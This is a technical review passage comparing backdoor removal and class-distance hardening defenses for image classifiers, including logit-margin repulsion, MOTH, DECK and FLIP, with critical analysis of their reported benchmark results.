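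One variant treats each class in turn as the target, so it needs no detection. It reduced the success rate of an all-to-all BadNets attack from 85.06% to 1.04% without losing accuracy. The search for one small shift is likely to miss this kind of attack. Amula and colleagues write that going through all the labels "simply ensures prototypes are well separated". This is plausible, but they don't report the distances between prototypes before and after the repair, so the separation is an assumption.

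### Widening the target's margin

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) work with the scores the final layer gives each class. They start with the same unlearning step as reconstructive neuron pruning, then take the class with the highest average log-probability as the likely target. This identified the target in all their tests.

If z_j is the score of class j and c is the target, the main loss for a picture of any other class is

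max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + 3)

The loss is zero when the target class scores at least three points below the highest-scoring class, and 2 when it scores one point below. A second term pushes the true class's score half a point above that of the highest-scoring other class. The program temporarily stops training the network to recognise the target class. It then removes the latent features whose connections to the target changed most, and a short round of ordinary training restores the target's accuracy.

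With clean images equal to 1% of the test set, this method reduced the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. It did nearly as well on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. These results are among the best for any removal method, though they come from the team that designed this one.

The method also worked on backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network. One such attack activates when the user rounds the weights to eight bits, and its success rate fell from 99.73% to 0.47%. Another activates when the user prunes the network. In the pruned network, attack success fell from 99.99% to 1.54%, but the unpruned network's accuracy dropped from 90.93% to 84.65%.

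The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) argues that a wide enough margin must stop the trigger. Suppose the trigger shifts the latent representation by v, and b is the strongest competing class before the trigger appears. The target can then gain at most

‖w_c − w_b‖ · ‖v‖

on its competitors. If the target trails by 3 points on every clean picture and the trigger can gain it at most 2.5, the target still trails by half a point. The proof is correct, but the defender doesn't know v and can't check whether 3 points is enough.

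The measurements in the supplement also suggest that the training stopped the attack more by weakening the trigger's effect than by widening the margin. In the poisoned network, the target already trailed by about 6 to 8 points on typical clean pictures, well over the required 3, and the trigger still overcame that margin. After the repair, the trigger caused a smaller latent shift that pointed less directly at the target.

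A test of the separate losses on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 gives a similar impression. The network learned slowly enough that ordinary fine-tuning left BadNets with a 92.70% attack success rate. Raising the required margin from 1 to 10 points lowered attack success from 69.57% to 4.84%. But the half-point term alone, which does not include the target class, lowered it to 9.83%. On a vision transformer, the half-point term alone left attack success at 64.91%, so the main loss matters more there.

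Of the methods that rearrange classes, this one comes closest to measuring separation after the repair. The supplement estimates what multiple of the trigger's latent shift is needed to reach the target class's boundary. For example, if the target trails by 3 points and the trigger gains it 6, half the shift is enough and the estimate is 0.5. If the trigger gains it only 1 point, the estimate is 3. For most pictures, the estimate was below one before the repair and above one afterwards.

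That covers one target class and one trigger's direction. Yang and colleagues did not measure the margins between other pairs of classes or search for new triggers in the repaired network. A wider score margin also doesn't by itself mean that the boundary is farther away. For an attacker, finding a small patch that makes the network classify cats as dogs might be as easy after the repair as before.

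## Hardening a model by enlarging class distances

Hardening increases the distance between classes, which removal methods rarely measure. A hardening method searches for small triggers that flip one class to another, then trains the network until only larger triggers work. MOTH does this for patches, and DECK does it for filters, warps and other changes that cover the whole image. Both come from the same group at Purdue University.

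### The best angle for a boundary

MOTH, short for "model orthogonalization", is named for the idea that two classes are hardest to confuse when the boundary between them crosses the line joining their centres at a right angle. *Model Orthogonalization* argues for this with a drawing. *DECK* calls it "provable" but gives no proof, though the proof is short for a flat boundary.

Let c_a and c_b be the centres of two classes, a distance D apart. A flat boundary is the set of points x where n · x = s. The vector n has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary, and s sets the boundary's position. If c_a is on the side where n · x is smaller, the distances from the centres to the boundary are

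from c_a: s − n · c_a

from c_b: n · c_b − s

When we add them, s cancels out:

n · (c_b − c_a) = D cos(t)

Here t is the angle between n and the line joining the centres. The cosine is largest at t = 0, so the total is largest when the boundary is perpendicular to that line.

Suppose D is 10 and t is 60 degrees. The two centres' distances to the boundary then total 5, so a boundary halfway between them is 2.5 from each. Turning the boundary until t is zero doubles the total to 10, or 5 from each centre. Sliding the boundary without turning it leaves the total unchanged. For example, sliding it one unit from there towards c_b changes the distances to 6 and 4.

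Real boundaries are curved, so a trigger may cross where the boundary bulges close to one of the centres. Pictures also vary within a class, and a trigger has to move most of them, not just the centre. If the pictures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 along the trigger's direction, moving 90% of them takes a shift about 2.6 longer than the distance from the centre to the boundary. If both classes form long, slanted clouds, a perpendicular boundary may cut through them and misclassify many pictures.

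The proof also uses straight-line distance, whereas MOTH adds up the values in a mask. If the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to each coordinate, a perpendicular boundary is not always best. For centres at (0, 0) and (3, 1), the distances from the two centres to the perpendicular boundary total 3.33, while the distances to the boundary x + y = 2 total 4. A perpendicular boundary is therefore a useful illustration of what the training aims for, but the proof doesn't establish that it is the best boundary for a real network.

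The similarity between classes also limits how far hardening can separate them. Deer and horses look so alike that no accurate network can keep them very far apart. When Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network, the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 iterations and then stopped growing, while the distance between deer and horse hardly grew.

### How MOTH works

MOTH, which Tao and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, continues training an existing network. Its stated goal is to maximize both accuracy and the sum of distances over all pairs of classes. No simple loss function captures that sum, because calculating it would require a trigger search for every pair, so MOTH works on one pair at a time.

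It begins with a warm-up that gives a rough estimate of the distances. It takes each class in turn as the target and searches for one trigger that sends pictures from all the other classes there. For each source class s and target t, it records how far the loss falls during the search:

u(s→t) = average of (loss at the start − loss at the end)

The average covers ten pictures of the source class. A class that looks very different from the target starts with a high loss, and every class ends with a low loss if the search succeeds. A large fall in loss therefore suggests a large distance. For the 43 German traffic signs, this method takes 43 searches instead of 1,806.

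The program then has to choose which pair to train on. Tao and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to divide the plays between the one that has paid best so far and the others. In MOTH each machine is a pair of classes, and the payoff is growth in distance. The program picks a random pair about 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the pair with the highest value of

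(1 − α) · u + α · v

v measures recent growth in the pair's distance, with each change counting half as much as the next. If a distance grows from 40 to 50 and then to 55, the relative changes are 0.25 and 0.10, so v is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.225. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 iterations, gradually replacing the warm-up estimates with measured growth.

This scheduler favours pairs whose distances grow quickly, which may not be those that most need hardening. An attacker who can choose any two classes will look for a close pair, such as cat and dog. But raising the distance from cat to dog from 32 to 42 adds the same amount to MOTH's sum as raising the distance from car to deer from 92 to 102. The random choices ensure that close pairs get some training, but the method doesn't give them priority.

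For the chosen pair, the program searches for two triggers at the same time, one for each direction. Each trigger has its own mask and pattern, but the program optimizes both with a single loss. The search works as in Neural Cleanse, except that each time the program stores a smaller trigger, it adds a little random noise to the current mask and pattern so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Next the program stamps each trigger on pictures of the matching victim class, keeps their true labels and trains the network on them. A picture of a cat with the cat-to-dog trigger is still labeled "cat", so the network has to rely less on the small feature the trigger exploited. The program then updates the pair's distances and chooses a pair again.

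A search from random values usually takes several hundred steps, many of them needed just to find any trigger that works. MOTH saves time by starting from the pair's previous trigger, which typically still flips 40% to 60% of the new pictures. Since the main task is then to shrink the trigger, MOTH also raises λ, the penalty on the mask's size, from 0.001 to 0.2. If no trigger works, it returns to the lower penalty in the next iteration.

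Training stops when accuracy has fallen by an amount the user set in advance. The reported distances therefore depend partly on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to give up.

### Why both directions have to move together

A simpler method trains against a plane-to-deer trigger in one iteration and a deer-to-plane trigger in another. Tao and colleagues found that this makes the distances oscillate. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the distance from plane to deer fell between iterations 250 and 400 while the distance from deer to plane kept growing. When they trained on both triggers in the same batch, both distances grew fairly steadily.

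In the flat-boundary example, training only on the plane-to-deer trigger slides the boundary away from the planes and towards the deer, changing the distances from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4. Training on the opposite trigger later slides it back. The total distance grows only if the boundary turns, which neither step requires. When both triggers are in one batch, a slide that helps against one makes the network more vulnerable to the other, so sliding no longer lowers the loss as easily.

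One-way training also enlarged distances unevenly for some classes. For example, distances into the ship class grew a lot, much more than distances out of it.

### What each part adds, and what it costs

Tao and colleagues tested the design by changing one part of it at a time on the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. Before hardening, the network had an accuracy of 91.52% and an average pixel distance of 53.49 between classes. They scored each variant by the average relative change in distance over all class pairs.

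| Version of MOTH | Accuracy (%) | Minutes | Average distance | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.34 | 30 | 109.70 | +108.62 |
| One direction at a time | 90.69 | 35 | 94.16 | +78.90 |
| No reuse of old triggers | 90.65 | 45 | 103.45 | +95.59 |
| Warm-up on every pair | 90.44 | 52 | 105.28 | +99.53 |
| No scheduler | 88.78 | 120 | 111.09 | +112.84 |

Training in both directions makes the clearest difference to the distances. The other parts mainly save time. Removing any one of them changes the average distance by at most 6%, which is less than the change of about 8% that the choice of pictures alone can cause. The version without a scheduler reached a slightly larger distance, but it took four times as long and lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 1.2. These results all come from one small network.

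The scheduler matters more when there are many classes. On a network for the 43 German traffic signs, MOTH took 74 minutes with the scheduler and 1,684 minutes (28 hours) when it trained every pair equally. Even with the scheduler, hardening took much longer than training the network from scratch, which had taken less than five minutes. Across nine normally trained networks, hardening took 57 minutes on average and the original training took 35.

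Hardening was also slow in an outside test. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports that hardening a network that reads handwritten digits took eight minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes for training it. According to the paper, hardening would take much longer for tasks with many more classes, such as face recognition.

*Model Orthogonalization* gives the average increase in class distance as 177.63% in its abstract but 149.9% in its conclusion. Its tables show average increases of about 120% for nine ordinarily trained networks, 53% for nine adversarially trained ones and 232% for 30 clean networks from the TrojAI competition. Averaging all 48 gives the abstract's figure, so the TrojAI networks account for most of it. The conclusion's figure may come from an earlier draft, since the conclusion also counts 15 model structures where the abstract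 counts 22. For an ordinarily trained network, the tables are a better guide than either overall figure, and they show increases of 55% to 190%.

### DECK and triggers that cover the whole picture

MOTH's training loop can use other kinds of trigger. Tao and colleagues tried a version whose triggers change only the average and spread of a picture's colours, and tested it on 28 networks with planted filter backdoors. Ordinary MOTH left five of these backdoors partly working, but the new version cut attack success to almost zero in 27 networks and to about 10% in the other.

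DECK, from June 2022, keeps MOTH's approach to choosing pairs but uses a much more flexible search. It first adjusts the colours of each picture x:

x′ = ((x − μ_x) / σ_x) · σ_b + μ_b

The mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x are computed from each picture, separately for red, green and blue. The search sets μ_b and σ_b, which are the same for every picture. Suppose a picture's red values have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the search sets μ_b to 140 and σ_b to 10. A red value of 120 then becomes 150.

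The adjusted picture then passes through the encoder, transformation layer and decoder that DECK also uses to measure distance. The transformation layer divides the features into a grid of regions and applies a different kernel, a small table of weights, to each region. Tao and colleagues trained the decoder once, on ImageNet, and used it for every network they tested.

The search adjusts the colour values and the kernels to minimise

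classification loss + α · (0.001 · F + 100 · S + 0.05 · M + N)

The classification loss is low when the network under test assigns the new picture to the target class. The other terms limit how much the picture changes:

- F is the difference between the features of the original and the altered picture.
- S penalises a loss of visual structure, such as the outline of an object.
- M penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
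- N keeps the colour values μ_b and σ_b close to the average for the pictures in the search.

The fixed weights bring these terms to a similar scale, and the program adjusts α as it searches. It then trains the network on the altered pictures with their true labels, as in MOTH.

### Why one search can imitate filters, warps and styles

In a filter or a warp, the new value of a pixel depends on its old value and on the pixels around it. Tao and colleagues analysed a simplified region of four pixels and found that DECK can change the first one by

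δ₀ = (u₀ − 1) · x₀ + u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + u₃ · x₃

where x₀ to x₃ are the original pixels and u₀ to u₃ are the kernel's weights. If u₀ is 1.2 and the other weights are zero, the pixel becomes 20% brighter, as it might under a filter. If u₁ is 1 and the others are zero, the pixel takes its neighbour's value, which shifts the region by one pixel. Different shifts in different regions produce a warp. A style such as DFST's sunrise colours changes colour and texture together, and the encoder's 64 feature channels give the search many combinations to work with.

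This analysis leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, so it explains the design but does not guarantee that DECK can reproduce any given attack. A patch does not fit the formula, because its colours do not depend on the pixels it covers. Tao and colleagues leave patches to MOTH.

The stripes of the SIG attack don't depend on the picture either, yet DECK found a trigger that worked 97% of the time on a network with a SIG backdoor, compared with 39% for the trigger that the older ABS search found. But DECK's pictures differed from the real striped ones by a mean squared error of 1,073, equivalent to about 33 brightness levels out of 255, and the stripes change a pixel by at most 20 levels. DECK probably found a different change that activates the same backdoor. That may be enough for training, since a network can stop responding to the attacker's pattern without being trained on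 that exact pattern.

### The decoder matters most

DECK's results depend heavily on how its decoder replaces the feature values that the encoder discards. The encoder keeps only the largest value in each block of four, and the decoder draws the other three at random from a normal distribution. Filling in zeros or copying the largest value would fix the ratios between the decoded values and limit which images the decoder can produce.

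Tao and colleagues tested the alternatives on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, using the feature distance as the measure.

| Version of DECK | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | +52.66 |
| Fill in zeros | +36.30 |
| Put the largest value back in its old position, zeros elsewhere | +4.63 |
| Copy the largest value | +3.52 |
| Take features from a deeper layer | +10.34 |
| No penalty on visual structure | +27.91 |
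| No penalty on colour values | +32.38 |
| No penalty on feature changes | +46.48 |
| No penalty on abrupt changes | +47.54 |

Accuracy stayed between 89.8% and 91.0% in every version. The comparison may be somewhat biased towards the complete version, because DECK's own search measures the distances and only the complete version trains on triggers made the same way. Still, the fall from 53% to 4% is probably too large for this to explain fully.

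DECK is also faster than MOTH. It took 17 minutes on this network and averaged about 20 minutes over the nine ordinarily trained networks. On ten larger TrojAI networks, it averaged 112 minutes each, compared with 509 minutes for their original training. Feature distance increased by an average of 61% over the nine networks.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether a defender could get the same effect by training for longer, since neural collapse spreads the classes out in latent space. Longer training raised a ResNet-20's average feature distance from 22.62 to 24.46 at 250 epochs and 24.63 at 300, while DECK raised it to 34.60. Longer training also only slightly increased the size of the trigger an attacker would need, though they did not report how close it brought the network to collapse.

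### Why small perturbations are not enough

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, but it doesn't cover all the changes a backdoor trigger can make. The usual version for CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, while a patch can turn a black pixel white, a change about 32 times as large. Adversarial training also perturbs each picture separately, whereas a trigger is a single change that works on a whole class.

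Adversarial training does increase class distances, sometimes by more than MOTH does. The table uses the pixel distances that Tao and colleagues measured.

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 91.52 | 53 |
| | Adversarial | 74.87 | 210 |
| | Ordinary, then MOTH | 90.34 | 110 |
| | Adversarial, then MOTH | 74.04 | 271 |
| SVHN, ResNet-32 | Ordinary | 95.15 | 55 |
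| | Adversarial | 92.94 | 78 |
| | Ordinary, then MOTH | 94.49 | 161 |
| | Adversarial, then MOTH | 92.52 | 138 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced almost twice the class distance that MOTH did, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points and took 463 minutes. On the house numbers in SVHN, MOTH produced about twice the distance that adversarial training did and kept more accuracy. Someone who needs protection against adversarial examples can apply MOTH after adversarial training, since in these two cases it increased the distances without weakening that protection.

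A universal adversarial perturbation is closer to a trigger, because one small change has to work on many pictures. But it has the same kind of per-pixel limit and usually no target class. One perturbation may turn some dogs into cats and others into horses, so training against it doesn't concentrate on any one boundary. In one ImageNet example, this training raised the distance from dog to cat only from 1,058 to 1,118, compared with 1,598 after adversarial training. Raising the per-pixel limit would allow stronger perturbations but also reduce accuracy. Training against universal perturbations worked better on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, where it raised the average distance to 96, not far below MOTH's 110.

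Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that a single universal perturbation affects classes very unequally. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it lowered the accuracy of every class except birds. Using a separate perturbation for each class reduced accuracy to around 10% or less in all ten classes.

Benz and colleagues trained networks on these class-wise perturbations. Under a universal attack, the ResNet-18 classified 93.0% of pictures correctly, compared with 88.5% after training on a single shared perturbation. Accuracy on clean pictures was about the same, at 93.6% and 93.7% respectively. This training is closer to enlarging class distance, because each perturbation works on a whole victim class. But the perturbations still have no chosen target class and can change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, so the result is only weak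 evidence that the network would resist a patch.

### Later work

Few later hardening methods seem to build directly on class distance, and the main ones involve members of the same group. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) changes how a detector searches for backdoors and leaves the network itself unchanged, though its title may suggest a successor to MOTH. It penalizes the search for using a class's ordinary features, so that a planted trigger stands out more clearly.

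*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a survey of natural backdoors in downloaded networks, retrained networks using MOTH's training loop with two new trigger searches. Training on patches also protected the network against related triggers it had not trained on. The success rate of patches whose position and pattern depend on the picture fell from 75% to 11%. Training on feature changes reduced the success rate of filter triggers from 48% to zero. Each kind of training protected much less against the other category of trigger, so a defender would probably need to train on both. The survey does not test whether one kind of training preserves the gains from the other.

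*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) applies class-distance hardening to federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train copies of a network on their own data and a central server combines their weights. (The label-changing attack called FLIP is unrelated.) A malicious client can plant a backdoor without showing anyone its data. With FLIP, the honest clients harden their copies before sending them back, which counteracts the poisoned updates when the server combines the weights.

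A client may have few or no pictures of some classes, so it can't always train in both directions. FLIP uses two-way training if the client has more than five pictures of each class. Otherwise, the client trains only from the class it has. One-way training could bring back the oscillation that MOTH avoids, unless other clients train in the opposite direction. Each client also stores its estimated distances so it doesn't have to repeat the warm-up when the server selects it again. Like MOTH, FLIP prioritizes pairs that are already far apart.

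Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simple case with one honest client, one malicious client and a single-layer network. If the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one, hardening can't lower the total loss on triggered images, so it can't make the backdoor stronger by that measure. They conclude that attack success must fall, but this doesn't follow, because the total loss can rise without changing any prediction. The honest client also can't check whether the recovered trigger is close enough without knowing the real one.

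In the experiments, the server chose ten clients per round from a pool of 100, and four of the ten were attackers. In the harder test, the attackers took part in every round once the network had been trained.

| Dataset | Accuracy without and with FLIP (%) | Attack success without and with FLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.71 → 96.62 | 100.00 → 1.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.35 → 72.99 | 99.99 → 17.65 |
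| CIFAR-10 | 77.83 → 71.28 | 84.73 → 22.90 |

These results also reflect a filter that rejects predictions with a confidence below 0.3 or 0.4, so they aren't due to hardening alone. Krum, which selects client updates that resemble one another, is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' claim that every existing defence failed in this test. On the digits, it left 0.14% attack success and kept accuracy at 97.59%, better than FLIP on both counts. On CIFAR-10, however, Krum's accuracy fell to 40.29%, and the other rival defences left attack success above 60%. FLIP was the only method that worked reasonably well on all three datasets, though it lowered accuracy by about seven points on two of them.

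## Removal and hardening compared on the same models

Two studies from the same group at Purdue, *Model Orthogonalization*, which introduced MOTH, and *DECK*, applied both removal and hardening to the same networks and then measured the distances between classes. The studies report identical accuracies and running times for the methods they share, so *DECK* seems to have reused the networks from the first study and measured them in a different way. Together, the measurements show how a single repair changed both the size of the patch an attacker needs and the strength of the filter.

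The table gives the main results. "Distillation" means neural attention distillation and "pruning" means adversarial neuron pruning. Each distance score is a relative change averaged over all pairs of classes. The first seven rows are averages over five clean networks, three trained on CIFAR-10 and two on the house numbers in SVHN. The last two rows are for networks with planted backdoors.

| | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Distillation | Pruning | MOTH | DECK |
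|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance, ordinary training (%) | – | +7.60 | −4.59 | – | +112.88 | – |
| Feature distance, ordinary training (%) | – | +0.22 | +1.57 | +1.58 | −0.27 | +63.89 |
| Pixel distance, adversarial training (%) | – | +10.91 | +4.84 | – | +53.18 | – |
| Feature distance, adversarial training (%) | – | −9.16 | +5.01 | −8.89 | −1.10 | +33.34 |
| Accuracy lost, ordinary training (points) | – | 1.16 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
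| Robustness lost, adversarial training (points) | – | 4.30 | 6.66 | 4.24 | none | 0.36 |
| Time, ordinary training (minutes) | – | 63 | 2 | 1 | 66 | 22 |
| Attack success after repair, five pervasive attacks (%) | 67.13 | – | 31.03 | 45.96 | 31.68 | 4.90 |
| Filter backdoors repaired, out of 34 | 17 | – | 21 | 15 | 28 | 34 |

### What removal does to a clean network

Removal methods barely change the average distance between classes in a clean network. On the pixel measure, Neural Cleanse raised the distances by 7.60% and distillation lowered them by 4.59%, while MOTH more than doubled them. The choice of test pictures alone makes a network's average distance vary by about 8%. If the measurements before and after a repair each have an independent error of that size, an average over five networks is uncertain by about five percentage points. The changes from Neural Cleanse and distillation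 are therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

The scores for individual networks vary more. Neural Cleanse raised the pixel distances by 14% in two of the CIFAR-10 networks but lowered them by 11% in the third, a VGG19, where distillation lowered them by 25%. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao and colleagues tested four more networks, three of them for traffic signs. The average scores across these four were +8.33% for Neural Cleanse, +5.13% for distillation and +128.60% for MOTH.

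Tao and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the designers of removal methods wanted to delete a planted backdoor and leave everything else alone. But that aim doesn't fully explain the small effect of Neural Cleanse, which, like MOTH, retrains a network on triggers with the correct labels. Neural Cleanse retrains against the one suspiciously small trigger it finds, and in a network with ten classes, an all-to-one trigger directly involves only nine of the 90 distances between classes. Another method in the same test trains against all-to-one triggers for every target class, and it raised pixel distances by 66.20%. Removal and hardening seem to differ mostly in how many pairs of classes the training covers and how often it repeats the search.

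None of the three removal methods changed the average feature distance by more than 1.6%. MOTH lowered it by 0.27%, so a network that MOTH has hardened against patches may be no harder to fool with a filter. DECK raised feature distances by 63.89%. On ten clean networks from the TrojAI competition, MOTH raised distances by 34.42% and DECK by 88.81%. Much of DECK's lead comes from a single ResNet-101, whose average distance rose from 4.69 to 13.10. Without that network, DECK's increase would be about 70%.

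Removing a backdoor can also reduce the feature distances in networks that have had adversarial training. Neural Cleanse and pruning lowered them by about 9% on average, mostly because of the two SVHN networks. Neural Cleanse lowered the distances in those two by 27% and 20%, and pruning by 19% and 16%. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, no change was larger than about 4%. In a network for German traffic signs, which is not in the table, the distances fell by between 21% and 23% with each of the three removal methods.

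On one of the SVHN networks, a ResNet-32, repair helped against one kind of trigger and hurt against another. Neural Cleanse raised the average pixel distance from 78 to 95 and lowered the average feature distance from 48 to 33, so an attacker would need a larger patch but only a weaker filter. MOTH had a similar effect, with scores of +75% for pixels and −17% for features.

Tao and colleagues also applied the repair methods to clean networks and then attacked them. On an untreated CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, triggers from DECK's search worked on about 80% of pictures. They still worked on more than 40% after Neural Cleanse, distillation or pruning, and DECK lowered the rate most. Removal may make new triggers somewhat less reliable even where the average distance hardly changes, but a clean network remains easy to attack.

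### What hardening does to a planted backdoor

MOTH is a strong removal method for patch-like triggers. Tao and colleagues tested it on 59 poisoned networks from round 4 of the TrojAI competition, in which a coloured polygon on a road sign makes the network misread signs of one class. They compared it with fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse and distillation, giving each method 5% of the original training data. MOTH removed all 59 backdoors and left an average attack success rate of about 1%, while the best of the other three methods left an average of 26.75%. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2% on average with every method.

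Neural Cleanse eliminated only seven of the 59 backdoors and brought four others below 25%. Each backdoor affects one victim class, and Neural Cleanse retrained the network only once, against the smallest trigger it found. The test therefore suits MOTH, which searches many pairs of classes. A version of Neural Cleanse that also searched many pairs would make a fairer comparison.

The five pervasive attacks in the table are DFST, Blend, SIG, WaNet and a clean-label attack. Before any defence, they succeeded 97.16% of the time on average. DECK cut this to 4.90%, and the other defences left it between 31% and 67%. These averages cover 16 networks, eight of which have backdoors from DFST, a style attack. DFST is unusually hard to remove because the attacker also retrains the network against the triggers that the ABS search finds, which leaves fewer obviously compromised neurons.

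Separating the DFST networks from the rest changes the comparison considerably. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the individual networks. In the last column, a defence succeeds if it brings attack success below 20%, a common rule described in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024).

| Method | Attack success, eight DFST networks (%) | Attack success, eight other networks (%) | Networks below 20%, out of 16 |
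|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 68 | 30 | 3 |
| Retraining on ABS triggers | 59 | 23 | 5 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 77 | 21 | 6 |
| Adversarial pruning | 81 | 10 | 6 |
| Distillation | 57 | 5 | 9 |
| MOTH | 57 | 6 | 9 |
| DECK | 7 | 2 | 16 |

On attacks other than DFST, the style attack, distillation did nearly as well as DECK and slightly better than MOTH. DECK's large lead comes from DFST, where every other method usually failed. Four of the DFST networks were trained on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training pictures, so the defender had 250 clean ones. On these four networks, DECK reduced attack success to between 2.67% and 12.33%, while no other method got it below 37%.

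A separate test used 34 more TrojAI networks with filter backdoors. DECK repaired all of them and left an average attack success rate of 0.55%. MOTH repaired 28, although it trains only on patches. Distillation repaired 21, fine-tuning 17, and pruning and ABS 15 each. Tao and colleagues write that distillation eliminated five more backdoors than fine-tuning, but their counts differ by four. They suggest that pruning failed because the competition's organisers had used adversarial training, which may make individual backdoor neurons less sensitive and harder to identify. ABS may have searched the wrong pair of classes.

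The abstract of *DECK* reports a drop in attack success from 99.06% to 1.94%. That figure combines all 50 networks, so the 34 filter backdoors count for about two thirds of it. The DFST results are more informative about style attacks.

MOTH was less successful against triggers that contain a lot of recognisable content. Tao and colleagues tested four networks with reflection backdoors and four with composite backdoors.

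| Backdoor and data | Attack success before (%) | After distillation (%) | After MOTH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, German signs | 83.33 | 20.83 | 0.00 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 (average of three) | 97.16 | 88.30 | 11.97 |
| Composite, handwritten digits | 99.51 | 97.10 | 17.60 |
| Composite, clothing | 97.20 | 92.10 | 38.00 |
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 87.60 | 46.80 | 44.50 |
| Composite, house numbers | 89.24 | 66.15 | 37.00 |

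A composite trigger replaces half the picture, so increasing the distance between classes might not be enough to block it. The reflection result for German signs is unusual because MOTH raised the network's accuracy from 71.22% to 87.50%. The original network was apparently poorly trained, so some of the improvement may come from further training.

Results from outside the Purdue group are more mixed. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* tested MOTH's published code against a new kind of backdoor. On handwritten digits, the attack still succeeded after MOTH 94.7% of the time when the attacker had only poisoned the data, and 97.3% when the attacker had trained the network. On German traffic signs, MOTH reduced attack success to zero when the attacker had trained the network. In the tests where MOTH weakened the backdoor, it also lowered accuracy noticeably.

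These tests suggest that a method can remove a trigger without separating the classes much. Distillation scored only +7.45% on the feature measure in clean TrojAI networks, yet it repaired 21 of the 34 TrojAI networks with filter backdoors. MOTH roughly doubles pixel distances in ordinarily trained networks, but some backdoors survive it, so separating the classes doesn't guarantee removal either. The two effects may be related, because the methods with larger feature scores in the clean TrojAI networks also repaired more of the filter backdoors. The evidence is indirect, because the distances and the attack success rates come from different networks.

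The removal methods that both studies compare with hardening are also fairly old. Newer ones, such as SAU, reduce attack success to very low levels in some benchmarks. The benchmark by Iwahana and colleagues includes SAU but neither MOTH nor DECK. No study has directly tested whether hardening still removes backdoors better than the best current removal methods.

Gu and colleagues compared seven methods on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor that responds to the Gotham filter. After Neural Cleanse, the attack still succeeded 70.49% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. A method called NPD, which inserts an extra layer trained to block triggers, cut attack success to 3.87% but lowered accuracy from 93.66% to 87.21%. Distillation cut attack success to 4.14% but lowered accuracy to 29.48%. A removal method can therefore stop a filter backdoor without training on filters,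 though in this test the successful methods lowered accuracy by at least six points.

### Side effects

The five methods in the main table lowered the accuracy of ordinary clean networks by about one to two points on average. The largest drop was in a small network for American traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy from 97.30% to 82.67%. That network had no planted backdoor to remove, so the loss brought very little benefit. This supports the advice of Li and colleagues to check for a backdoor before trying to remove one.

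On the 16 networks with pervasive backdoors, average accuracy started at 86.42% and fell to 84.77% with fine-tuning, 84.59% with DECK, 84.00% with MOTH, 83.60% with distillation and 82.14% with pruning. DECK removed the most backdoors and lost less accuracy than every other method except fine-tuning, so its success is less likely to come just from changing the networks more.

Distillation and pruning are much faster than hardening. Distillation took about two minutes per network and pruning about one, compared with 66 minutes for MOTH and 22 for DECK. Neural Cleanse, also a removal method, took 63 minutes, nearly as long as MOTH, because it searches for a trigger for every class before it retrains the network.

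Removal can also undo some of the benefit of adversarial training. Before repair, the adversarially trained networks classified an average of 47.0% of adversarial examples correctly. The average fell to 42.7% after Neural Cleanse, 40.3% after distillation and 42.8% after pruning. It was 47.6% after MOTH and 46.6% after DECK.

The largest loss of robustness was 20.1 points, from 51.2% to 31.1%, when Tao and colleagues applied distillation to a network for house numbers. Distillation also lowered the robustness of a network for German signs by 14.4 points, and pruning lowered that of one for American signs by 15.9 points. Losses on CIFAR-10 were mostly smaller, and a few networks became more robust. Distillation probably reduces robustness because its teacher has been retrained on ordinary pictures without adversarial examples. The teacher may lose some of its robustness, and the student then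 learns to imitate it. Anyone who applies a removal method to an adversarially trained network should measure its robustness again afterward.

### How the choice of search affects the scores

The scores may favour hardening, because each study measured distances with the kind of search that its own method trains on.

Tao and colleagues repeated the pixel measurement on one CIFAR-10 network with ABS, which replaces pixels completely instead of blending them.

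| Method | Score with Neural Cleanse search (%) | Score with ABS search (%) | Average distance with ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | – | 166 |
| Neural Cleanse | +14.39 | +86.27 | 271 |
| Distillation | +4.35 | +42.97 | 206 |
| MOTH | +107.60 | +289.68 | 490 |

The methods rank in the same order with both searches, which supports the claim that hardening separates classes more than removal does. But the ABS results make it much harder to conclude that removal leaves the distances between classes unchanged. Neural Cleanse achieved 30% of MOTH's gain with ABS, compared with 13% with the other search. Distillation achieved 15%, compared with 4%.

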